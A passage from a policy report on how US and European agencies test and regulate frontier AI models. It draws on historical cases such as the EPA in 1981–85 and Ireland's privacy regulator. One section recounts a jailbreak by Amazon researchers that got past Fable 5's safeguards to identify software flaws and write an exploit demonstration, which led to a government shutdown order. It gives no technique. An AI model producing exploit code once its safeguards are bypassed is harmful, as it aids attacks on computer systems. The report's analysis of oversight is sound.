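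Programs in bureaus led by appointees scored roughly five points lower than those in bureaus led by career managers, after Lewis adjusted for other differences between programs. Career managers had usually worked in the bureau before and stayed longer, and both were associated with higher scores. Appointees had more formal education and more experience managing private organizations, but neither was associated with higher scores.

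The scores came from a Republican president's own budget office, which had little reason to score his appointees low. But presidents may send appointees to the programs that are hardest to run, and Lewis could only partly correct for that. The five-point gap is also an average, and many appointees did well.

These results are a reason to value experience inside an agency when choosing a testing center's director. They don't show that Davies will do better than Cairncross, because both are appointees and the study didn't compare technical experts with political managers. A sensible compromise would be to pair an outside researcher as director with a career deputy who knows how to get a contract signed and expects to still be there in five years.

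Christopher Piper and Lewis found in *Do Vacancies Hurt Federal Agency Performance?* (2023) that agencies tend to perform worse when leadership posts are vacant. The direction of cause is hard to prove, since it is also harder to find a leader for a troubled agency. Piper and Lewis mainly studied posts that require Senate confirmation, so their work applies more directly to the national cyber director than to the head of CAISSI.

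An acting leader who may be gone in March will hesitate to start a two-year research program or challenge a cabinet secretary. CAISI's acting director also runs all of NIST, so he can't give the center his full attention. He may still be a better advocate for it than an unknown permanent director would be, because he has higher rank and an institution behind him.

### The Environmental Protection Agency, 1981 to 1985

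The Environmental Protection Agency changed direction twice in four years under two leaders chosen by the same president. In 1981, Ronald Reagan appointed Anne Gorsuch, a Colorado lawyer and state legislator who wanted to shrink the agency. She resigned in March 1983. Reagan then brought back William Ruckelshaus, who had led the agency when it opened in 1970. Ruckelshaus stayed until early 1985.

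Gorsuch broke up the central enforcement office, reorganized its lawyers repeatedly and asked for smaller budgets. The agency sent the Justice Department about 210 civil cases against polluters in fiscal 1980 and about 110 in 1982. Its workforce fell from roughly 12,700 in 1981 to 10,800 in 1983.

Reagan had campaigned on cutting regulation, and a president's appointee is entitled to seek fewer lawsuits and a smaller budget. But Gorsuch's managers also interfered with scientists' findings. In 1981, the agency's Chicago office wrote in a draft report that a Dow Chemical plant in Michigan was the main source of dioxin, a highly toxic pollutant, in nearby rivers. Headquarters let Dow review the draft, and the published version omitted that conclusion. The head of the Chicago office told Congress in 1983 that headquarters had ordered the change. John Hernandez, Gorsuch's deputy, defended showing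 Dow the draft, calling it scientific review.

In another case, agency scientists wanted to give priority to formaldehyde, a chemical used in building materials and clothing, because it had caused cancer in rats. John Todhunter, the appointee responsible for toxic chemicals, rejected their advice in 1982 after meetings with industry. He was a scientist and may have sincerely disagreed about the evidence, but critics could reasonably ask why the meetings had included companies but not environmental groups.

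Congress exposed much of this because it could demand documents and testimony. In December 1982, the House voted 259 to 105 to hold Gorsuch in contempt for withholding files on toxic waste sites on Reagan's orders. Rita Lavelle, who ran the waste program, lost her job in February 1983 and was later convicted of lying to Congress. More than a dozen senior officials left that year.

Ruckelshaus got Reagan to let him choose his own managers, and he hired people with experience of the agency. Two days after the Senate confirmed him in May 1983, he told staff that the agency would work "in a fishbowl". Senior officials had to publish their appointment calendars so that outsiders could see which companies they were meeting. He also secured more money for the agency. Civil referrals rose to about 250 in fiscal 1984 and 275 in 1985. The agency reversed Todhunter's decision on formaldehyde in 1984.

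Most of the career staff had been there throughout, so this is good evidence that leadership matters, but other things changed too. Ruckelshaus had a larger budget and about 1,600 more employees by 1985, and the scandal had made the White House anxious to avoid another. Referrals had also started to recover in fiscal 1983, partly before he arrived. Still, the staff who produced so few cases in 1982 produced many more within two years, so a lack of skill can't have been the main cause of the slump.

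The four questions for historical cases show why a similar recovery would be harder for the AI testing center:

| Question | EPA, 1981–1985 | CAISSI, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Could it compel firms? | Yes, under both leaders, though Gorsuch used the power less | No |
| Could it obtain information independently? | Partly, from its own laboratories, inspectors and state monitors | Only for models whose files are public |
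| Could it hire the experts it needed? | Yes, once the budget recovered | With difficulty, and it has lost several |
| How fast did the technology change? | Slowly | Very quickly |

Ruckelshaus inherited statutes he could start using again in his first week. A new CAISI director could resume publishing almost as fast, but would have no similar statutory powers. The center is also small enough that a few resignations could remove most of its experience in one subject. River pollution lasts long enough for a later administration to measure it again, but a report published two years late may cover an AI model nobody uses anymore.

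### Separating findings from decisions

In June 1983, Ruckelshaus told the National Academy of Sciences that the agency should separate judging how dangerous something is (risk assessment) from deciding what to do about it (risk management). The academy's research council had recommended a clear distinction that year, but it advised against putting the two jobs in different organizations because scientists who never spoke to the people making decisions might answer questions that were irrelevant to those decisions.

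An AI testing center could follow the same principle with a report in two parts. The evaluators would write and sign the first part, which would give their results, for example that the model broke into six of ten simulated banks, and describe how hard they had tried to make it succeed. The director or a more senior official would write the second part, explaining what the government would do and why. That official could disagree with the evaluators in writing but couldn't edit their section. Officials would remove any details too dangerous to publish and disclose in the public version that they had done so.

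This arrangement would leave elected leaders free to make unpopular choices. A president might accept a model's risk because banks needed the model to find flaws in their own systems, and voters could judge that decision. The president would find it harder to claim that the testers had found no risk.

The boundary between technical judgment and policy isn't always clear. An agency scientist who estimated formaldehyde's danger to people from a study of rats had to choose a method, and a more cautious method gave a more alarming answer. Ruckelshaus later acknowledged that the distinction was hard to maintain in practice. AI evaluators face the same difficulty when they decide how many weeks to spend looking for a dangerous ability. The leader should therefore agree to the methods and the amount of effort before the test begins, when nobody knows which company the result will reflect badly on.

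The rule would also need support outside the center, because a president who can dismiss a director over one report can probably get the next director to ignore the rule. H.R. 9363 would let the director choose whether to publish an evaluation. Congress could instead require the center to send the signed technical section to the relevant committees by a fixed date. Members could then read what the testers wrote even if the president had replaced the director.

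## Moving from test results to enforcement

After testers show that a model can break into six of ten simulated banks, officials must complete seven steps before the developer has to fix the model, withdraw it or pay a fine. Testers can do only part of that work, and their results alone don't make any real bank safer.

| Step | Who does it | What power they need |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain information | Investigators, with testers advising them what to ask for | To demand documents, logs and access to the model |
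| Verify it | Testers | To run their own tests without the developer's consent |
| Match it to a legal duty | Lawyers | A statute, rule or signed agreement that the developer may have broken |
| Choose a remedy | A senior official, advised by lawyers and testers | To order a fix, restrict or withdraw the model, or impose a fine |
| Give the company a hearing | An official who didn't build the case | To change or drop the proposed decision |
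| Defend the decision | Litigators, with testers as witnesses | To argue the case in court from a written record |
| Check compliance | Testers and inspectors | To return later, and to penalize a developer that ignores the order |

Most findings about AI would fail at the third step today, because hardly any law limits a model's hacking ability. A lawyer would usually have to prove something narrower, such as that the developer hid an incident or ignored its own published safety plan. Proving this depends more on emails and internal logs than on test scores, so an office with excellent testers could still lose the case.

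Because a developer can change a hosted model overnight, testers should record from the start the exact version they tested, the instructions they gave it and the tools it used. Without these records, the developer's lawyers can argue, perhaps correctly, that nobody can repeat the result.

The hearing matters because the developer may know that the testers used an old version, or that a filter on the public product blocks the attack. It is also the step an impatient official will most want to skip. A statute can let the official act first in an emergency and hear from the company a few days later.

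### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, the US government went from a finding to a worldwide shutdown in little more than a day. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. The two share an underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

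The evidence came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. Its researchers had found a jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the findings on June 11 during a White House call about something else. Officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so that day.

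On June 12, the administration told Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the models, and the Commerce Department set a 90-minute deadline. An order at 5:21 p.m. then required a license before any foreign national, even one living in the United States or working for Anthropic, could use either model. The company couldn't check its users' nationality, so it had cut off access for all of them by 10 p.m.

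The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic received. Fortune (2026) reported that Trump's former adviser David Sacks said chief executive Dario Amodei had refused to fix or withdraw the model. Officials called the order a last resort after hours of talks. Someone familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the government had never previously described the release as a national security threat. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter gave no details of the concern and that officials had provided only verbal evidence. These accounts are compatible if the warning and the order came on the same day.

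### Who decided, and what CAISI had tested

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the order, but Quartz (2026) reported that Trump personally authorized it. The National Security Agency had been pushing for emergency export controls before the public release of Fable 5, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan relayed. The agency was concerned about the growing list of organizations with access to Mythos, which included a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China.

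Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the order before a House committee in July. He testified that the State, Defense and Energy departments had not formally reviewed it, and that the law didn't require them to (S&P Global, 2026). He denied that the decision was "based on a phone call" and said it rested on an evaluation of the model's risks. When a member asked whether his bureau had done that evaluation, he pointed to CAISI.

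Anthropic also cites CAISI, but to make nearly the opposite point. The company says the center's researchers tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the repair and agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong". Kessler and Anthropic could both be right, since strong safeguards can still have a dangerous gap. But the June ban on publishing assessments prevents the public from reading the testers' conclusions or learning whether they examined Amazon's jailbreak before Lutnick signed.

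### The legal basis

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a license for a particular export. It regularly sends such letters to makers of chips and chipmaking equipment that sell to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. This letter was the first to cover every foreign national in the world.

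According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter cited two legal grounds. The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation covering exports that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. The law firm thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for worrying about those services, but says using the regulation against every foreign person was unprecedented.

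The harder legal question is whether someone who types a question into a model and reads the answer has received an export. Anthropic's users never receive the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. Mayer Brown notes that the bureau published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 saying that its rules did not cover remote use of cloud software, as long as no technology or source code was transferred. Congress is also considering a bill to let the bureau regulate remote access, which suggests that the bureau does not already have that power.

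Commerce's best answer is that a foreign laboratory could copy some of the technology without access to the weights through distillation, which means asking a model huge numbers of questions and training its own model on the replies. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* replies with a comparison to ordinary software. The bureau's rule on releases to foreigners inside the United States exempts compiled programs, even though a skilled engineer can work backward from one to its source code. The software comparison seems to be the stronger argument, at least for users in the United States.

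No court has settled the question, and Commerce never had to show a judge its evidence. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 but dropped its case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

### Eighteen or nineteen days

Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to the public on July 1, so reports of an 18-day shutdown and of a 19-day shutdown are both right. Mythos 5, which had never been open to the public, returned in stages beginning on June 26, when Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners.

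Anthropic got the controls lifted partly by training a new classifier, a smaller AI system that watches for dangerous requests. The company says the classifier blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time but also stops more harmless coding requests than before.

Anthropic also committed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing models, and report malicious activity, according to Lutnick's letter of June 30 as described in Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Commerce kept the right to bring back the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke these commitments. Spencer Fane, a law firm that had represented Legion LegalTech, objects that the letter sets no criteria for doing so and promises no notice, hearing or appeal.

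Political pressure may have helped too. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated. Four House members, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions, which Rep. Liccardo's office (2026) published. They asked who had tested the model, whether rival models had the same abilities, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted.

It is unclear how much danger the repair removed. Anthropic says that every model it tried, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration as Fable 5. If so, the government shut down a widely used product over a capability that criminals could already get elsewhere. But Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a strong interest in that result.

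### OpenAI's limits on GPT-5.6

On June 26, the day Commerce eased the limits on Mythos 5, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 but gave it to only a few customers. Quartz (2026) reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy had asked for the delay in wider release, and that chief executive Sam Altman told employees the government was approving access customer by customer. Quartz (2026) later noted that the access list went beyond the voluntary review in Executive Order 14409.

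| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| What the government did | Issued an order backed by civil and criminal penalties | Asked |
| When | Three days after release | Before general release |
| Who could use the model in the meantime | Nobody at first, then selected organizations for Mythos 5 only | About 20 partners |
| Time until the public could use it | 19 days for Fable 5 | 13 days |

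One advantage of acting before release was that OpenAI's customers never lost a product they were already using, and the company had time to plan. OpenAI still objected to the arrangement as a "long-term default" because it kept the best tools from software developers and people defending computer networks. The company presented the limits as a temporary step while the administration worked out a regular process.

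OpenAI had a choice, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at [its] disposal" if they didn't follow the executive order's voluntary route. An agreement made under that threat may work well as long as the threat is believable. If a court later ruled that Commerce had no power over access to hosted models, the next developer might refuse to make one.

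The GPT-5.6 limits also had no public rules. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that it is reasonable to review powerful models before release, but wants a time limit on each review, after which the developer could release the model. If officials wanted to restrict it for longer, they would have to name their legal authority and give written reasons, and the developer could appeal. These rules would not reveal how the government tests a model.

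### Fast powers that fit poorly

Commerce could act within hours because it used a power Congress had already granted for another purpose, so Lutnick needed no new statute, public comment period or vote. The bureau could also impose penalties that companies feared. Such speed matters a lot when officials believe a model is about to help somebody attack a bank.

But export law mainly controls who receives a technology and where, so it was poorly suited to fixing a jailbreak. As written, the order let an American criminal in Ohio use Fable 5 but barred a Canadian working on Anthropic's safeguards. The criminal lost access only because Anthropic couldn't tell users' nationalities apart. A developer that checked passports could have obeyed the order without fixing the jailbreak.

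Commerce's remedy was also crude. It could require a license and then negotiate the terms for lifting that requirement, but the provisions it cited don't set safety standards for models. A product-safety regulator could have ordered Anthropic to block the technique within a week while leaving the rest of the service running.

The bureau's staff also police chips and other controlled goods. S&P Global reported that the bureau had asked Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million, and that it hadn't added anyone to its export blacklist since October 2025. More money would help the bureau catch smugglers, but it would also need staff who can assess a jailbreak, or a formal right to CAISI's help.

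Congress could preserve the government's ability to act quickly by allowing an emergency restriction that expires after perhaps 14 days. In that time, the government would have to show the developer its evidence, hold a hearing and decide whether to continue the restriction. Anthropic says it supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases through a fair process set by statute. The FRONTIER Act's temporary restrictions could provide that power, though the bill would also need to provide the staff.

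### The EU AI Office

The European Union wrote the law first. Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the AI Act since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them on August 2, 2026. All these developers must document their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Those with the most advanced models must also assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, such as a cyberattack or a loss of human control.

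This gives European lawyers a legal duty to cite, which Commerce lacked. The act also covers most of the other steps. The Commission's AI Office can demand documents, run its own tests on a model if the documents aren't enough, and require the developer to reduce a risk. The Commission can also restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. Before imposing a fine, it must tell the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply. The company can challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

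The maximum fine is 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). For a developer with €20 billion in turnover, that would be €600 million. The Commission can fine a company for refusing to provide information or access to a model, as well as for breaking the safety rules.

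The Commission set up the office in early 2024 within its digital department, largely by reorganizing a directorate that had supported European AI research and industry. The Commission planned for about 140 staff, and the office had more than 125 by 2025. Many of them still fund research or help companies adopt AI, so the team that supervises developers is much smaller. The UK AI Security Institute, which has no power to impose fines, has roughly 200 people, more than the entire office.

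The arrangement also combines promoting an industry with regulating it, as the Atomic Energy Commission did. European officials who want local AI companies to grow may hesitate to impose expensive duties on them. This conflict is less severe for now because most of the leading developers are American.

Outside experts add some capacity. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* describes a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, a lead scientific adviser from Oxford, and online tools for submitting complaints and whistleblower reports. The panel can alert the office to a dangerous model, but permanent staff still have to build the case.

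The office sent its first requests for information within weeks. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the earliest to August 24, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29. According to Mondaq, one group of requests covered security, outside evaluations and how models are monitored after release. The Commission didn't name the recipients, but they reportedly included some of the most advanced developers. The other group went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published training summaries or joined informal talks with the office.

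In the autumn, the Commission also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) treated the incidents as the first test of the new powers. By early December, the Commission had not announced any fine against a model developer or any order to change or withdraw a model, so it was still, at least publicly, on the first of the seven steps.

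Four months is too short to call that a failure. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took a year after opening to announce its first case, even though it had experienced bank examiners. But *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) quotes Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that called for vigorous enforcement, as saying that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years". The Commission also has a political reason for caution. When it announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with serious consequences.

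### Ireland's Data Protection Commission

The EU has already tried giving one small office strong powers over the world's largest technology companies. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, a privacy law that took effect in May 2018, a company deals mainly with the regulator in the country where it has its European headquarters. For Meta, Google, Apple, TikTok and many others, that country is Ireland.

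On paper, Ireland's Data Protection Commission is stronger than the AI Office. It can demand documents, inspect offices and order a company to stop using personal data. It can also fine the company up to €20 million or 4 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The commission had about 30 staff and a budget of less than €2 million in 2014. By 2023, it had grown rapidly for a public body, to more than 200 staff and a budget of about €26 million, but Meta alone earned that much revenue about every two hours. The commission also had to answer thousands of complaints a year from people who couldn't get their records from an employer or a bank.

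Its large cases took years:

| Subject | Case began | Decision announced | Approximate time | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp's explanations to users | December 2018 | September 2021 | 2 years 9 months | €225 million |
| Meta's legal basis for personalized ads | May 2018 | January 2023 | 4 years 7 months | €390 million |
| Facebook's data transfers to the United States | August 2020 | May 2023 | 2 years 9 months | €1.2 billion |
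| TikTok's data transfers to China | September 2021 | May 2025 | 3 years 7 months | €530 million |

Other European regulators influenced the first three fines. They can object to a draft decision, and if Ireland doesn't accept the objection, a board of national regulators settles the dispute. Ireland had proposed fining WhatsApp no more than €50 million. In the Facebook transfer case, it had proposed no fine because it thought an order to stop the transfers was enough.

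Companies also appealed, and Ireland can't collect a fine until the courts confirm it. By late 2024, the commission had imposed more than €3 billion in fines and collected only about €20 million.

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a human rights group, argued in 2021 that Ireland had become the bottleneck for privacy enforcement across Europe. It calculated that 98 percent of the major cases referred to Ireland were still unresolved. Some critics suspected that Ireland was reluctant to upset companies that provided many of its jobs and much of its tax revenue.

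The commission disputed the group's figures. Helen Dixon, who led it until 2024, said that counting large decisions ignored the many complaints her staff had settled without one. She also stressed that companies had a right to fair procedures and that a rushed decision could be overturned in court. By its own count, the commission imposed about two-thirds of the privacy fines across Europe in 2022.

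Dixon was right that the office wasn't idle, and deciding quickly doesn't help a regulator that then loses in court. But her argument doesn't explain why other regulators wanted such different fines in the same cases. The regulators disagreed partly about how strict to be, and more staff wouldn't have changed that. The number of large decisions rose as the staff grew, though it might have risen anyway because the first investigations were ending.

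On the four questions for historical cases, Ireland seems to have had an easier job than an AI regulator will have. Ireland could compel companies and, at least in law, obtain information independently, although its investigators relied heavily on companies to explain their own systems. It could hire good privacy lawyers, but technology companies in Dublin paid engineers more. The technology changed at a moderate pace. The basic complaint about Meta's ads was still relevant when the decision came more than four years later, but a decision about an AI model would usually arrive after the developer had replaced the model.

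The AI Office avoids part of the Irish problem because it supervises general-purpose models directly for the whole EU, so no single country's economy depends on its decisions. It could still be overwhelmed if several large developers contested cases at once. The EU has since agreed to deadlines for cross-border privacy investigations, mostly of 12 to 15 months, which will apply from 2027. The AI Office could set itself shorter deadlines, and could order a developer to reduce an urgent risk before deciding on a fine.

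### State enforcers and the Federal Trade Commission

American states have also given AI work to offices created for other purposes. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow safety plans and to report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, whose staff mostly prepare for wildfires, earthquakes and floods. The staff can record and pass on a report, but they would need outside help to judge whether a model had evaded its developer's control. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation.

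New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It creates an office in the Department of Financial Services, which can charge developers for the cost of supervision and has examiners who are used to questioning powerful companies. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York's choice of agency looks better than California's for routine supervision, though bank examiners will need as much technical training as California's emergency planners.

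In Illinois, the attorney general represents the state and would normally handle a court case under its frontier law. All three attorneys general have experienced consumer-protection lawyers, but none has a large team of AI evaluators. Sharing one team of experts would therefore make more sense than having each state compete for its own.

An official confirmed to Reuters in September 2026 that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Unlike the government's AI testing center, the commission can demand documents and sworn answers. Its main consumer-protection statute forbids unfair and deceptive practices, so the commission could bring a case against a company that lied about its safety tests. Proving that a model was too dangerous to sell would be much harder under that law.

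The commission usually can't fine a company for a first offense under that statute. It normally gets an order first and can then seek penalties if the company violates that order. It has little more than a thousand staff to police competition and consumer protection across most of the economy, and few of them can test a frontier model. The testing center's evaluators could supply that expertise, but the confidentiality clause in H.R. 9363 would bar the commission from using information that developers had given the center to regulate them.

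## Checking whether the mandate was carried out

Most of the work in an AI mandate never reaches a court or a newspaper, so somebody has to check whether agencies did it. A checker can look for four things. For a clearinghouse that helps hospitals fix flawed software, they would be:

- A document exists, such as the clearinghouse's charter.
- A procedure operates, so staff receive reports of flaws and send out patches.
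- Outsiders change their conduct, and hospitals install the patches sooner.
- Risk falls, and fewer attackers get into hospitals' computers.

Documents are the easiest to count because a charter is dated and anyone can look for it online. They are also the weakest evidence, since an agency can write a charter without hiring anybody. Changes in conduct and risk are harder to measure and to attribute to the agency. If hospital break-ins fell by a fifth, the cause might be the clearinghouse or the arrest of one criminal gang. Break-ins could also rise despite the clearinghouse's excellent work, because attackers had better AI models than the year before.

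### The 2022 audit of earlier AI mandates

Lawrence and colleagues mostly checked for documents and procedures. Their audit covers earlier mandates, so it is not evidence about Executive Order 14409. Some of the 45 requirements they checked had a deadline, some called for a product without setting a date, and others were continuing duties, such as an instruction to "consider" something. The team gave agencies the benefit of the doubt when the public evidence was ambiguous.

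| Source of the requirements | Total | Implemented | Not implemented | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 order on AI leadership | 23 | 9 | 1 | 13 |
| 2020 order on trustworthy AI in government | 16 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| AI in Government Act of 2020 | 6 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| All three | 45 | 12 | 7 | 26 |

The 12 verified requirements are 27 percent of the total, well below the "fewer than 40 percent" in the paper's summary. (The main text says 11, but the appendix lists 12.) The 26 unknowns don't count as failures, because an official who considers AI while writing a budget may leave no public record. Four of the seven clear failures came from the statute, and agencies missed every deadline it set, so putting a duty into law didn't make agencies act on time. Some of the verified requirements were also carried out late, including the White House budget office's guidance on regulating AI, which came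 about 16 months after the deadline.

That guidance told agencies with regulatory powers to publish plans for AI. Nobody published a list of the agencies it covered, so the researchers estimated one. Of the 41 agencies on their list, 36 (88 percent) had no plan online. Counting published plans gives equal weight to the Energy Department's, which had "None" in every section, and the Department of Health and Human Services', which identified four planned regulatory actions and 11 statutes that let the department regulate AI.

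The requirement to publish an inventory of AI uses had similar problems. Of 220 agencies, 168 had no inventory, though some of them may not have used AI. But even among 49 agencies that an earlier study had found using AI, 23, or 47 percent, had no inventory. Homeland Security published one, but it left out a facial-recognition system that checks travelers at the border, even though the department had described that system publicly elsewhere.

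The requirements mostly covered the government's own AI work, so even a perfect score wouldn't have meant that any developer behaved more safely. Checking may have helped, though, since at least eight agencies posted an inventory or an explanation after the researchers released their results in December 2022.

### The success and revocation of Executive Order 14110

Agencies did much better under Biden's October 2023 order, which led to a budget office memo requiring each agency to appoint a chief AI officer and publish a plan for following the administration's rules on using AI. *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (Wang, Suzgun and colleagues, 2025) found that by October 20, 2024, 30 of 35 large agencies (86 percent) had published either a plan or a statement that they didn't use AI, compared with 12 percent for the earlier AI plans.

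The 86 percent covers only large agencies, so the comparison makes the newer effort look slightly better than it was. Among all 266 agencies in the study, 55 had published something. The improvement is still too large to dismiss. Wang and colleagues attribute it to White House leadership. The government also tracked progress on one central website and told agencies where to post their inventories, which made gaps easier to see.

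Many of the plans lacked detail. Of the 42 agencies that filed one, 25 reported writing guidance on generative AI, 14 mentioned safeguards, and only nine explained how the safeguards worked. Of the new chief AI officers whom agencies had named publicly, 89 percent did the job alongside an existing post, such as chief information officer, and only one agency had hired somebody from outside government. About two-thirds of agencies hadn't specifically asked for AI money in their next budget.

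The White House said that agencies had met every deadline under the order. The Government Accountability Office checked 13 requirements on managing and staffing AI, due in March 2024, and found all of them "fully implemented". Its finding is better evidence than the White House's claim because its auditors work for Congress and can ask agencies for files. But these early requirements are a small part of the order, and outside researchers had more trouble confirming the rest.

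Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, the same month that Wang and colleagues' paper came out. The effect on each task depended on what it had already produced. The AI Safety Institute kept testing models and later got a new name. Agencies still had to publish inventories, because Congress had required them by statute in 2022. The budget office wrote new guidance in April 2025 but kept the chief AI officers. The Commerce Department never finalized a rule it had proposed in September 2024 to make developers report their largest training runs, which was one of the order's most direct demands on companies.

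An agency could meet every deadline in an order and still produce little that lasts. A good scorecard would also record whether each result is backed by a statute, a budget or permanent staff that could outlast the order.

### Vacant posts and overloaded offices

When a task is late, a checker should look at staffing before blaming anybody's attitude. According to Lawrence and colleagues' summary, Bolton, Potter and Thrower's study of 22,000 regulations found that vacancies, thin staffing and heavy workloads held back the president's priority rules and kept the White House's review office from doing its own job properly.

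The study concerns the review of written rules, so its findings may not apply in the same way to building a hacking test. But the same pressures are easy to find in Executive Order 14409. CISA has a part in five of the order's eight tasks with deadlines, which it received after losing about a third of its workforce and while it had no confirmed director. For each late task, a checker could record who held the responsible post on the deadline, how many people worked on the task, and what else they had to finish that month.

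### A scorecard for Executive Order 14409

The scorecard shows each task's status in early December 2026. "Unverifiable" means the government has not made the evidence public, so the task has neither passed nor failed. "Not checked" means a result may well be public, but the scorecard doesn't assess it.

| Task | Deadline | Public evidence | Operating? | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defend national security systems | July 2 | Not checked | Not checked | What changed beyond work already under way |
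| Defend the War Department's systems | July 2 | Not checked | Not checked | The same |
| Issue CISA directives and guidance | July 2 | Not checked | Not checked | Whether agencies obeyed any new directive |
| Form the cybersecurity clearinghouse | July 2 | Launch announced on July 14 | Yes, by the government's account | How many flaws it has helped to fix |
| Look for grant money | July 2 | Not checked | Not checked | Whether any applicant received money |
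| Expand Tech Force hiring | August 1 | Not checked | Not checked | How many specialists the new routes placed |
| Develop the classified benchmark and threshold | August 1 | None that outsiders can inspect | Unverifiable | Which models exceed the threshold |
| Design the voluntary access framework | August 1 | An official confirmed on August 3 that it was final | Unverifiable | Its text, start date and participants |

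### Gold Eagle

The clearinghouse, which the administration named Gold Eagle, is the easiest of the eight tasks to assess. National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* called it the first operational step under the order's clearinghouse provision. The announcement came 12 days after the deadline, but the work may have started earlier. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* described it as "already operative" on July 14, and the White House said it had begun collecting reports of flaws and deciding which were most urgent.

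If that account is right, Gold Eagle passes the first two tests, because it exists and does something, but the rest is less clear. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) noted that the administration hadn't specified which agency would run it day-to-day, how it would protect sensitive data, or how it would fit with CISA's existing programs. The Record placed it in the Treasury. By September, *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a law firm alert, listed the Treasury, CISA and the War Department as joint managers. Both descriptions can be true, but companies need to know which agency to contact when they have an urgent flaw to report.

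Resources are another concern. The White House (2026) said Gold Eagle used the government's "existing authorities and resources", which is consistent with the Treasury making no specific budget request for it. Staff have presumably given up other work to work on it.

The clearinghouse can't order a company to fix anything, so its success depends on whether companies cooperate. Companies get legal protection in return for sharing information, but National Law Review warned in the summer that Congress had authorized the main protections only through September 30, 2026. Geller (2026) reported in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* that experts also thought the government's promises were overblown, though the program could still help organizations decide what to patch first.

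That more modest goal is measurable. Gold Eagle could publish the number of serious flaws it receives each month, the median time until a patch is available, and the share of participating banks and hospitals that install the patch within two weeks. The monthly count would show that the procedure operates, and the installation rate would show whether it changes what banks and hospitals do. Publishing these figures would not reveal any unpatched flaw to attackers.

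Judging whether risk has fallen is much harder. On November 24, the Treasury's financial-crimes office disclosed that somebody had gained unauthorized access to a "limited subset of its systems", according to International Business Times UK's *US Treasury's FinCEN Investigates Unauthorised Access to Some Systems*. The breach doesn't show that the clearinghouse in the same department failed, because the office hasn't said how the intruders got in. They may have used a stolen password, which no patch would have stopped. A fairer test is how often attackers use a flaw that Gold Eagle already knew about, and how long it had known.

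The managers may also change. Federal News Network's *Treasury FinCEN systems latest to be hit by cyber incident* (2026) reported in late November that the White House was reorganizing how it handles cyber policy and operations. A procedure that worked in September needs another check after such a reorganization.

### The unpublished testing framework

On August 3, a White House official confirmed that the voluntary framework for evaluating new models was final but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the framework had met its August 1 deadline, but that the White House wouldn't say who had seen it or when companies would start using it.

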